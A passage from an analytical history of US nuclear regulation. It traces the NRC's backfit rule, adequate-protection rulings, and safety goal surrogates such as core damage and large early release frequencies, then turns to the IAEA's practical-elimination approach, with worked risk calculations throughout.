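The court relied partly on the absence of a cost-benefit test in the Act. Congress had written such a test into a flood control law as early as 1936, so it knew how to require one. The court also cited a 1961 case in which the Supreme Court indicated that, when deciding whether to let a plant operate, the regulator could not consider how much the company had already spent building it. In 1973 the regulator had argued that a plant "is no safer because it is needed".

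That last argument is sound, because the danger to a plant's neighbours depends on the plant and not on the demand for its electricity, but it does not settle how much danger is too much. Judge Williams made this point in a separate opinion. He imagined an expensive safety measure with a modest chance of saving lives, at a time when energy was so scarce that losing nuclear power would cause a severe economic crisis. The crisis might kill more people than the measure would save, and he thought this should affect what counted as adequate protection. He also thought the court did not need to rule on the question, since the NRC and UCS agreed that cost had no place in section 182(a).

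Williams did agree with his colleagues about the second tier, and gave a good practical reason. Some safety devices are cheap to build into a new reactor but very expensive to add to an old one. If the NRC could never consider cost, it would have to require such a device either in no plants or in all of them, including those where the benefit did not justify the expense.

The NRC did not appeal. It published a revised rule in the Federal Register (1988), the government's official journal, on 6 June 1988. The new rule exempts three kinds of backfit from both the "substantial increase" test and the cost test:

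- those that bring a plant into compliance with NRC requirements or its owner's written commitments;
- those that are necessary for adequate protection;
- those that define or redefine what level of protection is adequate.

It also obliges the NRC to order any backfit that adequate protection requires.

### A legal minimum without a number

The new rule still did not define adequate protection. UCS worried that the NRC would set the level so low that every improvement would face a cost-benefit test, and the utilities worried that it would be so high that no improvement would face one. They also disagreed about the NRC's past decisions. UCS said the NRC had never ordered a backfit that went beyond adequate protection, while the utilities' group said the NRC had never found compliance with its regulations insufficient.

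The NRC replied that nobody could yet write a general definition of adequate protection, and that most of its regulations rested on ideas of adequate protection that could not yet be quantified. It also thought UCS overestimated how often the phrase would matter. The first question about a proposed backfit was whether the plant complied with existing requirements, and often that was the only question necessary. Most of the backfits the NRC ordered at individual plants in the first year of the 1985 rule were for compliance.

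UCS sued again, asking for objective criteria to separate the two tiers, and lost. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1989), the D.C. Circuit held that because the Act does not define adequate protection, the NRC did not have to either. The agency could decide what the phrase meant case by case, using its technical judgement. UCS also argued that the rule was biased because its list of factors included trivial costs, such as NRC staff time, but left out the large savings from avoiding an accident. The court answered that the list was not exhaustive and that the staff could consider any other relevant information. It left UCS free to challenge particular uses of the rule later.

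This was a reasonable reading of the Act, but it weakens the 1987 decision in practice. Although the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, no calculation can show that it has misclassified a measure. Commissioners who think a measure is too expensive can classify it as going beyond adequate protection, and a court will usually defer to their technical judgement.

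In two letters from 1989, quoted in the NRC's history, the ACRS accepted that a plant that followed the regulations could be presumed adequately safe. But it wanted the NRC to judge the regulations themselves by whether the plants licensed under them, as a group, met the safety goals. The NRC staff preferred to treat the goals as an aspiration that plants might not reach.

The Commission sided with the staff in June 1990. It said that adequate protection was a finding about a particular plant at a particular site, whereas the goals were for general use, and that there was no need to define adequate protection or link it directly to the goals. It noted that the plants in a sample of risk assessments already did better than the QHOs, which might or might not mean that its regulations were too strict. But it considered the estimates too uncertain to use as licensing standards.

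The committee's proposal would have partly defined "adequate" protection without setting a numerical limit for any single plant. If the plants as a group had missed the goals, the NRC would have known that its regulations were too weak. After the 1987 decision, however, if missing the goals meant that the regulations did not give adequate protection, the NRC would have had to tighten them regardless of cost, based on estimates that it did not trust enough to use in licensing. The Commission kept the goals separate from adequate protection, so it could still consider cost when deciding whether to tighten regulations to meet them.

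### The safety goal screen

A second-tier backfit must first increase protection substantially, and then be worth the cost. In 1993 the Commission defined "substantial" as "important or significant in a large amount, extent, or degree", but set no threshold. It wanted the staff to be able to make qualitative as well as numerical arguments.

The NRC's 1995 guidelines for analysing proposed regulations nevertheless gave the staff a numerical screen. For a proposed reactor backfit, the staff estimate the reduction in mean core damage frequency (CDF) and the probability that, if the core were damaged, the containment would fail early or radioactive material would bypass it. A grid combines the two estimates and shows when the staff should go on to a full cost-benefit analysis and when managers have to decide. If a proposal satisfies the screen, the NRC treats the increase in protection as substantial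 and has only the cost left to consider.

The scale for core damage frequency (CDF) comes from the limit of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, which the Commission left out of the 1986 policy but accepted in 1990 as a useful benchmark. The guidelines treat a reduction of at least that size as clearly substantial. A plant with a CDF already below the benchmark cannot achieve such a reduction. At a plant with a CDF of 5 in 100,000, for example, eliminating the risk of core damage would reduce the frequency by only half that amount. For these plants, the decision depends on smaller reductions and on the containment.

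The staff give more emphasis to a proposal if the chance of early containment failure or bypass in a core damage accident is above 1 in 10, because the same reduction in core damage frequency then prevents more early releases. For example, a change that cuts core damage frequency by 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year prevents 50 early releases per 10 million reactor-years if the containment would fail early in half of core damage accidents, but only 1 if it would fail early in 1 accident in 100.

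The screen leaves some room for judgement. Under the guidelines, the staff should include earthquakes and other external events where they have the data, and add qualitative arguments because estimates for such events are very uncertain. An office director can also decide that the criteria do not apply to a proposal.

### What a person-rem is worth

The NRC staff need a price for averted radiation dose to compare a backfit's benefit with its cost. The $1,000 per person-rem in the 1983 trial policy was in 1983 dollars, and the NRC was supposed to adjust it for inflation. The 1986 policy dropped the figure, but the NRC continued to analyse costs and benefits, as it had done voluntarily since 1976.

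In 1985 the staff group evaluating the goals concluded that the $1,000 price of averted dose was high enough to cover damage to property outside the plant as well as illness and death. The group also wanted analysts to count the owner's losses in an accident as a benefit of preventing it, but to leave out anything that farmland, lakes or parks were worth beyond their economic value, because this was so hard to measure.

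If the price did cover health alone, dividing it by the chance that one rem causes a fatal cancer would give the value the NRC placed on preventing a death. Scientists' estimate of that chance rose sharply around 1990, after researchers had recalculated the doses received by survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and followed the survivors for several more years. The new evidence favoured the view that radiation raises a person's cancer risk by a percentage of the normal risk, instead of by a fixed amount. Cancer becomes much more common with age, so this view predicts many more deaths as an exposed population grows old.

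In *Evaluation of Recent Reports on Health Effects of Low-Level Ionizing Radiation*, Taylor (1990), the NRC's executive director for operations, recommended that the agency assume 500 fatal cancers per million person-rem in the meantime, about twice the figure its staff had been using for accidents. His staff had already halved the risk seen at high doses, because a dose does less harm when people receive it slowly. They also said that a factor of two was within the uncertainty of accident calculations.

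The doubling of the risk estimate matters more for the price. At the old estimate of about 250 deaths per million person-rem, $1,000 per person-rem comes to about $4 million per death averted. At the new estimate of 500, it comes to $2 million. To keep valuing a life at $4 million, the NRC would have had to raise the price to $2,000. Adjusting for inflation raises it further, since $2,000 in 1983 had about the same buying power as $5,200 in 2020. At the new risk estimate, $5,200 per person-rem values a life at about $10 million.

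Suppose a new backup pump would cut a plant's core damage frequency by 1 in 100,000 per year for its remaining 20 years. The chance that the pump prevents an accident in that time is about 1 in 5,000. If an accident would expose the surrounding population to a million person-rem, the pump averts an expected 200 person-rem, or a tenth of a cancer death. At $5,200 per person-rem, averting that dose is worth about $1 million. On health grounds alone, the pump would be worth buying for $800,000 but not for $3 million.

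The answer is sensitive to several assumptions that analysts could reasonably make differently:

| Change to the example | Expected dose averted | Worth at $5,200 per person-rem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 person-rem | $1.04 million |
| The pump cuts CDF by 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 person-rem | $10.4 million |
| The analyst discounts later years at 7 percent | Equivalent to 106 person-rem | $550,000 |
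| The containment holds, and the dose is 2,000 person-rem, as at Three Mile Island | 0.4 person-rem | About $2,000 |

The owner's losses can matter as much as the dose. If an accident would cost the owner $5 billion, a 1 in 5,000 chance of avoiding it is worth another $1 million, which doubles the total benefit. UCS was therefore right that leaving these savings off the rule's list was an important omission, although the court was also right that the rule allowed the staff to include them.

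### Whether the goals became a ceiling

Unlike the ALARA test that the ACRS proposed in 1980, the screen can remove a proposal before the staff compare its cost with its benefit. Suppose a better way of testing valves would cut CDF by 1 in a million per year and cost $20,000 over 20 years. On the assumptions used for the pump, it would avert 20 person-rem, worth $104,000, or five times its cost. But the reduction is only a hundredth of what counts as clearly substantial under the guidelines, so the staff could drop the proposal. Thirty such measures would together cut CDF by 3 in 100,000 per year, but each could fail the screen on its own. The goals would then limit what the NRC demands, at least outside the first tier.

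A 2001 draft revision of the safety goal policy gives some support to this view. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, recommended the draft to the Commission as a description of current practice. On the commissioners' instructions, the draft said that the safety goals "are not limits, but goals". It also said they gave guidance on "how far to go when proposing safety enhancements". Goals used in this way restrain the regulator more than the plant owner, because a plant could miss them without breaking any rule, but the staff would have a reason to stop asking for improvements once a plant met them. The Commission decided not to issue a revised policy, saying that the staff needed to concentrate on other work.

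In the NRC's defence, the screen has no effect on the first tier. If a plant breaks a requirement, or new information shows that a hazard is much greater than the NRC had believed, the agency can order a change without applying the screen or the cost test. A regulator also needs a stopping point, since engineers can always suggest another improvement. Each one takes staff time, and some make the plant harder to operate. An estimated reduction of 1 in a million may be smaller than the error in the estimate, in which case the NRC would be ordering work without knowing whether it would help.

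These are good reasons to ignore very small improvements, but they don't justify a threshold as high as the "substantial increase" test sets. If a measure is cheap, well understood and worth several times its cost, the NRC gains little by also requiring its benefit to be large. The cost of the analysis is a reason to skip a measure worth $10,000, but a poor reason to skip one worth $500,000.

The NRC is also somewhat inconsistent in how it uses its risk estimates. In 1990 the Commission thought they were too uncertain to hold a plant to, yet five years later its guidelines let the staff use them to reject an improvement. This is partly defensible, because the screen uses the change in CDF, where many of the errors cancel. But a backfit's calculated value also depends on estimates of how likely the containment is to fail and how many person-rem an accident would cause, and the errors in those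 estimates do not cancel.

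## Core damage and large release frequencies as working targets, from 1987

The 1986 policy sets its limits in deaths, but NRC staff screen backfits using core damage and containment failure, which engineers call surrogates for the health objectives. The NRC needed surrogates because checking a QHO at a particular plant takes a complete Level 3 PRA, while estimating the CDF takes only Level 1. Each level adds its own error, and *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000) pointed out that the last level also depends on the weather and the local roads, which the plant's owner does not control.

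### The committee's hierarchy

In May 1987 the ACRS told the Commission that the staff's plan for putting the policy into practice was unsuitable. According to the NRC's history, the committee wanted the staff to judge regulations by the goals, rather than individual plants, and to keep assessing some plants as a sample. It also arranged the goals in four levels:

1. the two qualitative goals;
2. the two QHOs;
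3. a large release less than once in a million reactor-years;
4. objectives for the plant itself, including a mean core melt frequency below one in 10,000 per reactor-year "for all but a few existing plants", and less than a 1 in 10 chance that a melt leads to a large release.

Each level was supposed to be simpler than the one above and consistent with it, but not so strict that it amounted to a new policy. But a plant that barely met both fourth-level objectives would have a large release once in 100,000 reactor-years (0.0001 × 0.1), ten times as often as the third level allowed. The committee called its containment figure a minimum, so it was not claiming that the two levels matched.

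The committee also wanted an objective for how well people ran the plant, because PRAs at the time mainly modelled the design of its systems. Nobody had worked out how to write one. The Commission agreed that operation was vital, but thought it could not be quantified in the same way, and told the staff to treat it as a major source of uncertainty.

### The search for a definition of "large"

The Commission supported the hierarchy in November 1987, but the third level could not be used until someone defined a large release. In 1989 the staff suggested defining it as a release that could cause an early death outside the plant. They saw no need for a separate cancer surrogate because they expected the early-death objective to be harder to meet.

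The Commission wanted to define a large release by the release alone, so that the result would not depend on who lived nearby. An NRC staff paper listed several candidates, including a dose of 25 rem at the site boundary, a much higher dose that would kill someone there, and a fixed percentage of the radioactive material in the core. The staff chose the amount that could quickly kill at least one person at a representative site. The Commission approved this definition in 1991, but the staff still had to calculate the amount.

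In May 1993 they reported that, at a frequency of one in a million, any definition of a large release would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the QHOs. The Commission had known in 1990 that the guideline was stricter, but thought the difference was within a factor of ten.

The staff were stuck because the guideline's strictness depends on how many people a large release kills. The early-death objective allows a yearly risk of 5 in 10 million. If large releases happen once in a million reactor-years and each kills half the people within a mile, the average person there has exactly that risk. If each kills fewer than half, the guideline is stricter than the objective. At the same frequency, a release just big enough to kill one person at a site with 2,000 people within a mile gives the average person a risk of 5 in 10 billion a year, a thousandth of what the objective allows. The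 Commission's factor of ten holds only if a large release kills at least 1 in 20 of the people within a mile.

The cancer objective is even easier to meet, because it allows a yearly risk of 2 in a million. Large releases at the guideline frequency would not exceed that limit even if each one eventually killed everyone within 10 miles.

The ACRS agreed that the staff should stop trying to define a large release. It argued that a definition would either replace the existing goals or, if it matched the QHOs, add nothing to them. This argument holds if the QHOs cover everything a regulator should prevent, but a release can drive thousands of people from their homes without killing anyone quickly. A one-in-a-million guideline would have limited such releases far more tightly than the QHOs do. The staff treated this difference as a mistake in the guideline, though it might equally have been a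 gap in the QHOs. The Commission ended the work in June 1993.

### One in 10,000 and one in 100,000

In June 1990, the NRC accepted a CDF benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor-year and, for the new designs then under review, a one in 10 limit on the chance of containment failure after core damage. These designs were improved versions of existing reactors.

The Commission warned the staff not to let the containment limit discourage prevention. The limit could do so because it is a ratio. Suppose a plant's core would melt 10 times in 100,000 reactor-years, and the containment would hold in nine of those accidents. The plant just meets a limit of 1 in 10. If the owner then eliminates five of the nine contained accidents, the containment fails in one of the remaining five, and the plant no longer meets the limit although it has become safer.

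A release frequency does not have this problem. In 1995 the Electric Power Research Institute introduced the large early release frequency (LERF) in a guide for plant owners. It covered two kinds of core damage accident: those in which radioactive material bypassed the containment, and those in which the containment failed no later than four hours after the molten core broke through the reactor vessel, and badly enough to empty within an hour. In both cases the material had to escape "unscrubbed", without water or a filter removing much of it on the way.

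The NRC staff adopted the idea in 1997 with a looser definition. A large early release was a significant, unmitigated release that came before people nearby could evacuate effectively, so that it might injure or kill them soon afterwards. The staff set the limit at one in 100,000 per reactor-year. Callan (1998), the NRC's executive director for operations, explained in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* that his staff had derived this figure from the early-death objective, using the Level 3 calculations in the NRC study NUREG-1150. Focusing on early releases let the staff define the kind of release that kills people quickly and then calculate how often the QHO would allow it. They had previously chosen a frequency first and failed to find a definition of "large" that fitted it.

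### The arithmetic between surrogates and health objectives

Two multiplications connect the surrogates to the QHOs:

- early-death risk = LERF × the chance that such a release kills the average person within a mile;
- cancer risk = CDF × the chance that a core damage accident gives the average person within 10 miles a fatal cancer.

A plant with a LERF of one in 100,000 meets the early-death objective of 5 in 10 million if a large early release kills no more than 1 in 20 people within a mile. A plant with a CDF of one in 10,000 meets the cancer objective of 2 in a million if an average core damage accident causes fatal cancer in no more than 1 in 50 people within 10 miles.

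The cancer condition is very easy to satisfy. The objective allows a release that gives people within 10 miles an average of 10 rem, or a half-percent chance of a fatal cancer, once in 2,500 reactor-years. If only 1 in 10 core damage accidents led to a release that bad, the objective would allow a core damage accident every 250 reactor-years. In an August 1996 letter that Callan reproduces, the ACRS similarly said that a CDF derived from the QHOs could be greater than one in 1,000 per reactor-year. With 100 reactors, one in 1,000 means a core melt every ten years. So the figure of one in 10,000 is a separate judgement that core melts should be rare even if they kill nobody, and cannot come from the QHOs.

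The table applies the two multiplications to four invented plants. Unless a plant's description gives different figures, a large early release kills 1 in 100 people within a mile, and a core damage accident gives a fatal cancer to 1 in 500 people within 10 miles.

| Plant | CDF (limit 1 × 10⁻⁴) | LERF (limit 1 × 10⁻⁵) | Early-death risk (limit 5 × 10⁻⁷) | Cancer risk (limit 2 × 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
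| A: ordinary plant | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| B: frequent core damage, good containment | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| C: blocked roads, so a release kills 1 in 10 within a mile | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| D: containment nearly always fails, but a day late, with an average dose of 10 rem within 10 miles | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

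Plant B misses the CDF target although it comfortably meets both health objectives. Plant C meets both surrogates but fails the early-death objective. Plant C's result can happen because the LERF limit is the same for every site, while the chance of dying in a release depends on how many people live nearby and how quickly they can leave. In April 1997 the ACRS said that someone should calculate a LERF for each site to see whether the staff's figure was suitable. One member, Thomas Kress, wanted a single value strict enough to work at every existing site. The committee also said that analysts did not yet know enough about accidents during shutdown, or those that hamper the emergency response, to say which QHO would be harder to meet in those conditions.

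Plant D is the most worrying of the four. Nearly every core melt there leads to a serious release, yet it passes all four tests because people have time to leave and a 10-rem dose kills few of them. Callan's staff warned that a plant could meet a CDF goal and the QHOs even if it had poor means of limiting an accident after the core melted. They thought a LERF goal would help, but LERF does not count late releases, so Plant D would still pass.

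Annual averages can also hide brief periods of high risk. The ACRS gave the example of a plant whose CDF rises to one in 100 per reactor-year for a day, perhaps because several safety systems are out of service at once. That day adds nearly 3 in 100,000 to the chance of core damage, more than a quarter of the target for the whole year, yet the plant could still meet the target on average. The committee asked the staff for guidance on such periods, but in 2000 Travers recommended leaving them to the NRC's maintenance rule and keeping them out of the safety goal policy.

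### Judging changes at individual plants

Plant owners often ask the NRC for permission to change part of the basis of their licence, for example to test a pump less often or keep a generator out of service longer for repairs. In 1997 the staff published a draft of Regulatory Guide 1.174, which explains how owners can use a PRA to support such a request.

The ACRS had recommended judging a request on both the plant's present risk and the size of the proposed change. It wanted three regions, where some increase in risk would be acceptable, unacceptable, or subject to further analysis by the staff. In its draft, the staff expected a plant with a CDF above one in 10,000 or a LERF above one in 100,000 to propose only changes that did not increase that frequency. Plants with a LERF between one in a million and one in 100,000 fell into a region that called for management attention. The staff thought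 this preserved the intent of the abandoned large release guideline.

Suppose an owner wants to test an emergency generator every three months instead of every month. A fault could then go unnoticed for longer, which would raise CDF by 1 in a million according to the PRA. The NRC could accept this at a plant with a CDF of 4 in 100,000. If the plant's CDF were 15 in 100,000, the NRC would expect the owner to avoid the increase, perhaps by combining the request with an improvement elsewhere in the plant that reduced CDF by at least as much. The ACRS supported such packages because it thought changes should be judged by their overall effect on risk.

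As well as presenting a good calculation, the owner has to preserve defence in depth and adequate safety margins and keep any increase in risk small. In the revised policy he proposed in 2001, Travers gave a legal reason for keeping increases small. If the NRC approved a large increase, cancelling it later might count as a "substantial increase" in protection, and the agency could end up ordering the owner to undo a change it had just allowed.

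The guide reversed the Commission's 1990 position that the goals should not be used for decisions about individual plants. In January 1997 the Commission tentatively agreed to let the staff use them for such decisions. The ACRS saw no alternative, since the NRC licenses plants one at a time. The guide is more defensible than a licensing limit would be, because it is based partly on changes in risk. But the thresholds of one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 still apply to the plant's total risk.

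The thresholds can stop an owner from adding to the risk at a plant above one in 10,000, but they do not oblige the owner to reduce it. To require a reduction, the NRC has to rely on the backfit rule. At a public workshop in November 1999, a representative of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, feared that the NRC would use revised safety goals to relax its regulations, and doubted that current PRAs were valid. The concern about relaxation was reasonable, because this guide exists mainly to help the NRC decide when an owner may do less.

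### Whether American plants meet the targets

In November 1988 the NRC asked every plant owner to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and to estimate the likelihood of core damage and of a release. These reviews were called individual plant examinations. The NRC did not require PRAs, but most owners had completed one by 1995, though their quality varied.

In July 1997 the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, told the staff that "several operating plants" had a CDF above the target of one in 10,000, according to the plants' own examinations.

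The plants did better on the QHOs. The Commission said in 1990 that the plants in a sample of PRAs met the objectives with room to spare. In 2001 Ralph Beedle of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote that the vast majority of plants that met the surrogates had large margins to the QHOs. His organisation had an interest in saying so, but the NRC staff took a similar view, and Travers wrote that a CDF goal of one in 10,000 could be more restrictive than the QHOs for most plants. The ACRS's figure is consistent with this. If a plant can have a CDF of one in 1,000 and still meet the QHOs, a plant with twice the target CDF has at most a fifth of the permitted risk.

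The ACRS was more cautious about the industry as a whole. In 1997 it noted that the examinations showed a wide range of risk among plants, and it thought some plants likely posed more risk than the safety goals allowed. It did not say which plants or which goal.

By the calculations of the 1990s, American plants generally met the QHOs by a wide margin, and most but not all met the CDF target. A plant with a wide margin could still meet the QHOs despite a large error in the estimated dose or in the number of people who evacuate. The margin is less reassuring about accidents that the analysts left out or understood poorly, because nobody knows how much of it those accidents would use up.

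### New reactors and the industry's stricter target

By 1990 the companies designing the next generation of reactors were aiming for a CDF of one in 100,000 reactor-years, a tenth of the NRC's benchmark. The Electric Power Research Institute called this a goal for protecting the owner's investment. To protect the public, it proposed that any accident expected more than once in a million reactor-years should give a dose below 25 rem half a mile from the plant. General Electric adopted the CDF figure for its advanced boiling-water reactor.

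The Commission said in June 1990 that it "applauds such a commitment" but would not turn the industry's design objectives into requirements. Later that month it rejected one in 100,000 as a CDF target for advanced designs. It had already told the staff that existing and future reactors of the same general type should have the same subsidiary objectives. The staff could still propose extra requirements for a new design if they thought the design needed them to meet the safety goals.

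The refusal has some merit. If a regulator turns every ambitious design target into a legal minimum, companies will learn to announce less ambitious ones. One in 100,000 is also harder to verify than one in 10,000, because rarer and less familiar failures make up more of the total. But the refusal left the NRC without a numerical CDF standard for holding new plants to the better performance it said it expected. In 1986, Commissioner Asselstine had asked for stricter goals for future plants, and this was the NRC's second chance to adopt one.

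In 1993 the NRC also approved a containment goal for new designs with passive safety systems, which rely on natural forces such as gravity. Under this goal, the containment should stay leaktight for about 24 hours after core damage begins in the more likely severe accidents. This partly addresses the weakness of Plant D, since the goal concerns releases that come too late to count towards LERF.

The NRC also kept using the large release frequency in reviews of new designs, although it never defined a "large release". General Electric chose a dose threshold that it considered much lower than "large", without trying to define the term, and argued that a plant that met this threshold would also meet the guideline. In 2012 the Commission decided that a new plant should switch to LERF by the first loading of fuel, after which the staff would stop using both the large release frequency and the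 containment failure limit.

Calculated risks for new designs are at least ten times lower than for operating plants, so new plants start well below the thresholds in Regulatory Guide 1.174. An owner could in principle use up much of that margin through a long series of small changes without crossing any threshold.

### The attempt to rewrite the policy

By the late 1990s the NRC staff routinely used two numbers that did not appear in the safety goal policy. In August 1996 the ACRS recommended making a CDF of one in 10,000 a fundamental goal, equal to the QHOs. In July 1997 Jackson asked the staff for their views on this and set out arguments for and against it.

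She wrote in favour that the NRC already treated the figure as a fundamental goal in practice, that a CDF derived from the QHOs might be unacceptably high, and that a limit on core damage would express defence in depth. The arguments against were that several plants missed the figure and that it was hard to justify from society's point of view. The first objection is weak, since the NRC insisted that its goals were not limits. The second is better, because people can compare a 0.1 percent increase in the risk of death with risks they already accept, but they have no similar comparison for a core melt that harms nobody outside the plant.

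Callan's staff reported in May 1998 and asked for another year. In *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (1999), who had succeeded Callan, preferred to emphasise accident prevention in words and leave the CDF figure as a subsidiary objective. There was little enthusiasm outside the agency, and industry representatives at the November 1999 workshop said that making the subsidiary figures fundamental goals would create a new and much more conservative safety goal.

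In March 2000 Travers recommended a modest revision to the policy. It would add a qualitative goal of preventing severe core damage, include the CDF and LERF figures as subsidiary objectives, and delete the one-in-a-million guideline for large releases. In June the commissioners accepted the two figures and the deletion but voted three to two against the new qualitative goal, as the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2000) shows.

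Most members of the ACRS wanted to go much further and urged the Commission to write a new policy with upper limits as well as goals. A CDF above about one in 1,000, or a LERF above about one in 10,000, would be unacceptable. Travers had responded to an earlier version of this idea that the backfit rule already worked in much the same way. That is true, but the rule's upper boundary is adequate protection, which has no numerical value, and the ACRS's limits would have supplied one. Three of the ACRS's own members thought the plan premature, and the Commission put it off until the agency had more experience with using risk estimates in regulation.

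The new chairman, Richard Meserve, gave a different reason for keeping the CDF figure subordinate. He thought that people could manipulate the results of a PRA by subtly changing its assumptions, and that they might "tweak" their models to comply if the figure were treated as a limit. The same concern applies even when the figure is subordinate, because an owner whose plant is slightly above one in 10,000 already has a reason to look for favorable assumptions before asking for a change under Regulatory Guide 1.174.

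The staff submitted the revised text in January 2001. Larkins reported in *Proposed Revision to the Commission's Safety Goal Policy Statement for Reactors* that the ACRS had no objection. Beedle objected for the Nuclear Energy Institute in a March 2001 letter. He complained that the staff had not asked for public comment on controversial additions, including text that implied the NRC should use the surrogates as absolute measures of adequate protection at individual plants.

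On 16 April 2001 the Commission rejected the revision by four votes to one. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2001) contains the commissioners' reasons. Meserve thought that small changes to the policy would distract the agency from its larger effort to base regulations on risk, and that this effort would eventually justify a more significant revision. Nils Diaz thought a new text might cause instability and would add little to what other NRC documents already contained. Jeffrey Merrifield said the benefits did not justify the staff time. Greta Dicus, who cast the only vote in favour, called the revision "modest, reasonable, and timely".

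The cost argument is not very convincing, because Travers had estimated in 2000 that the work would take less than one person-year. The other objections are stronger, since the staff could keep using both figures without a new policy. But Callan's staff had pointed out in 1998 that putting the CDF figure in the policy would expose it to wider public comment than it had received when the Commission adopted it in 1990. The rejection left the 1986 text unchanged, and it had still not changed when the NRC published its history in 2025. The 1986 text mentions the large release guideline that the staff abandoned in 1993, but not the CDF and LERF targets that replaced it.

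## International Atomic Energy Agency targets and practical elimination, from 1988

In the early 1990s the NRC declined to set a stricter core damage target for new reactors and gave up trying to define a large release. Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, did propose a stricter target for new plants. They also asked designers to rule out the accidents that cause the worst releases from those plants, instead of setting a frequency for those releases.

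### The advisory group's targets

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) advises the IAEA's director general. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident affected several countries, INSAG argued that all countries and plant types needed common safety principles. It published a set in 1988 and revised it in the IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999), which kept most of the original text.

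In the 1999 edition, the target is for severe core damage to occur less than about once in 10,000 reactor-years at existing plants and no more than once in 100,000 at future plants. INSAG thought designers could meet the target for future plants by considering multiple failures and severe accidents from the start, for instance by making systems simpler and less likely to fail together.

INSAG also wrote that good accident management at existing plants could make a large release at least ten times less likely. A plant that just met the core damage target would then have a large release at most once in 100,000 reactor-years. For new plants, INSAG gave no release frequency and asked for the "practical elimination" of accidents that could lead to large early releases. The same factor of ten would have given one in a million reactor-years, the frequency in the NRC's abandoned guideline. Designers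 were to plan for later containment failures, so that people nearby would need only protective measures limited in area and time.

INSAG's general aim, similar to the NRC's, was for nuclear power to be no riskier than competing sources of energy. INSAG defined risk as the probability of each accident multiplied by its harm, added up over all accidents. But it thought probability and harm were often so uncertain that it was more useful to treat them separately, which may be why its targets are frequencies and not limits on deaths.

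By 1999 the world's nuclear plants had run for about 8,700 reactor-years. At the target rate of one severe core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number in that time is 0.9. At least two occurred, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The difference is small enough to be chance, and INSAG believed that improvements after those accidents had lowered the frequency, but the record was not evidence that plants had met the target.

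INSAG's principles were only advice. The IAEA did not ask governments to comment on the draft and did not adopt the report as one of its safety standards.

### From a release frequency to practical elimination

The term "practical elimination" first appeared in 1993, in safety objectives for the pressurised water reactors that France and Germany planned to build. *The "practical elimination" approach of accident situations for water-cooled nuclear power reactors* (2020), from France's technical safety institute, IRSN, explains the reasoning. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, designers began to add equipment to limit the harm from a core melt. But some melts could set off a violent event that suddenly broke the containment, and nobody could devise realistic equipment to deal with the consequences and show that it would work, so the only option was to prevent those accidents. Because nobody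 can prove that an accident will never happen unless it is physically impossible, the objective became to eliminate them "practically".

The IAEA added practical elimination to SSR-2/1, its standard for reactor design, in 2012. Its guide to applying the standard, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024), limits the concept to accidents that could cause an early or large release and that no reasonably practicable measure could mitigate. The designer must show that such an accident is physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely.

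The guide also defines a release as early if protective measures outside the plant would be necessary but unlikely to be fully effective in time, and as large if measures limited in time and area would not be enough to protect people and the environment. Neither definition depends on how many people would die. Plant D in the previous section, whose containment nearly always fails a day after a core melt, met both American health objectives because people had time to leave. It would probably fail under these definitions, because an average dose of 10 rem within 10 miles would require protective measures over a wide area.

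The IAEA also says that a low probability of core damage is no reason to stop looking for ways to protect the containment. Commissioner Asselstine's proposed limit on containment failure would have had a similar effect.

European regulators disagree about how far practical elimination should extend. *Practical Elimination Applied to New NPP designs*, a 2019 report by the Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA), said that all WENRA members applied it to early containment failures but only some applied it to late ones. IRSN would generally reserve it for large early releases. If a containment slowly overheats, operators have time to act and engineers can predict events better, so IRSN wants equipment that limits the release. It worries that a designer could declare an accident practically eliminated to avoid installing such equipment. IRSN's approach seems right to me for design,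 but it must not become a reason to accept a large release merely because it comes late.

### Core melt at high pressure

One accident that designers have to eliminate is a core melt in a reactor still at high pressure. When the molten fuel breaks through the steel vessel, the pressure blows it into the containment. The fuel then heats the air directly and releases more heat through chemical reactions, and the containment may burst.

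The designer first has to identify the ways this could happen. The IAEA recommends both listing the physical events that could break a containment and going through every accident sequence that leads to a core melt. A high-pressure melt typically starts with a small leak, or with coolant boiling away through a relief valve. The search has to cover every operating state, including shutdown, when the containment may be open.

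The second step is to add a design feature that prevents the accident. For a high-pressure melt, this is usually a set of valves that operators open once a melt looks unavoidable. The valves must bring the pressure very low before the fuel breaks through the vessel, without damaging the containment. Pressurised water reactors usually rely on operators to open the valves because an automatic system might open them by mistake during normal operation. The designer must show that the operators would have the right information, enough time and access to the controls, and that the valves' supporting systems are as reliable as the valves.

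The last step is to demonstrate that the accident is either physically impossible or extremely unlikely. In a pressurised heavy water reactor, the fuel sits in many separate pressure tubes, which fail quickly when the fuel overheats. This releases the pressure before much of the core can melt, so a high-pressure melt is physically impossible. An ordinary pressurised water reactor relies on valves and operators to lower the pressure, and under the IAEA's guide a claim of impossibility cannot depend on moving equipment or human action. Its designer must therefore show that the accident is extremely unlikely, using a physical analysis of how fast the pressure falls and a PRA of the valves and operators.

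If the core started to melt at high pressure once in 200,000 reactor-years, and the valves or operators failed to release the pressure 1 time in 100, the accident would happen once in 20 million reactor-years. If operators under stress failed 1 time in 10, it would happen once in 2 million. The physical analysis matters as much as either figure, because valves that open on demand but release the pressure too slowly would not prevent the accident.

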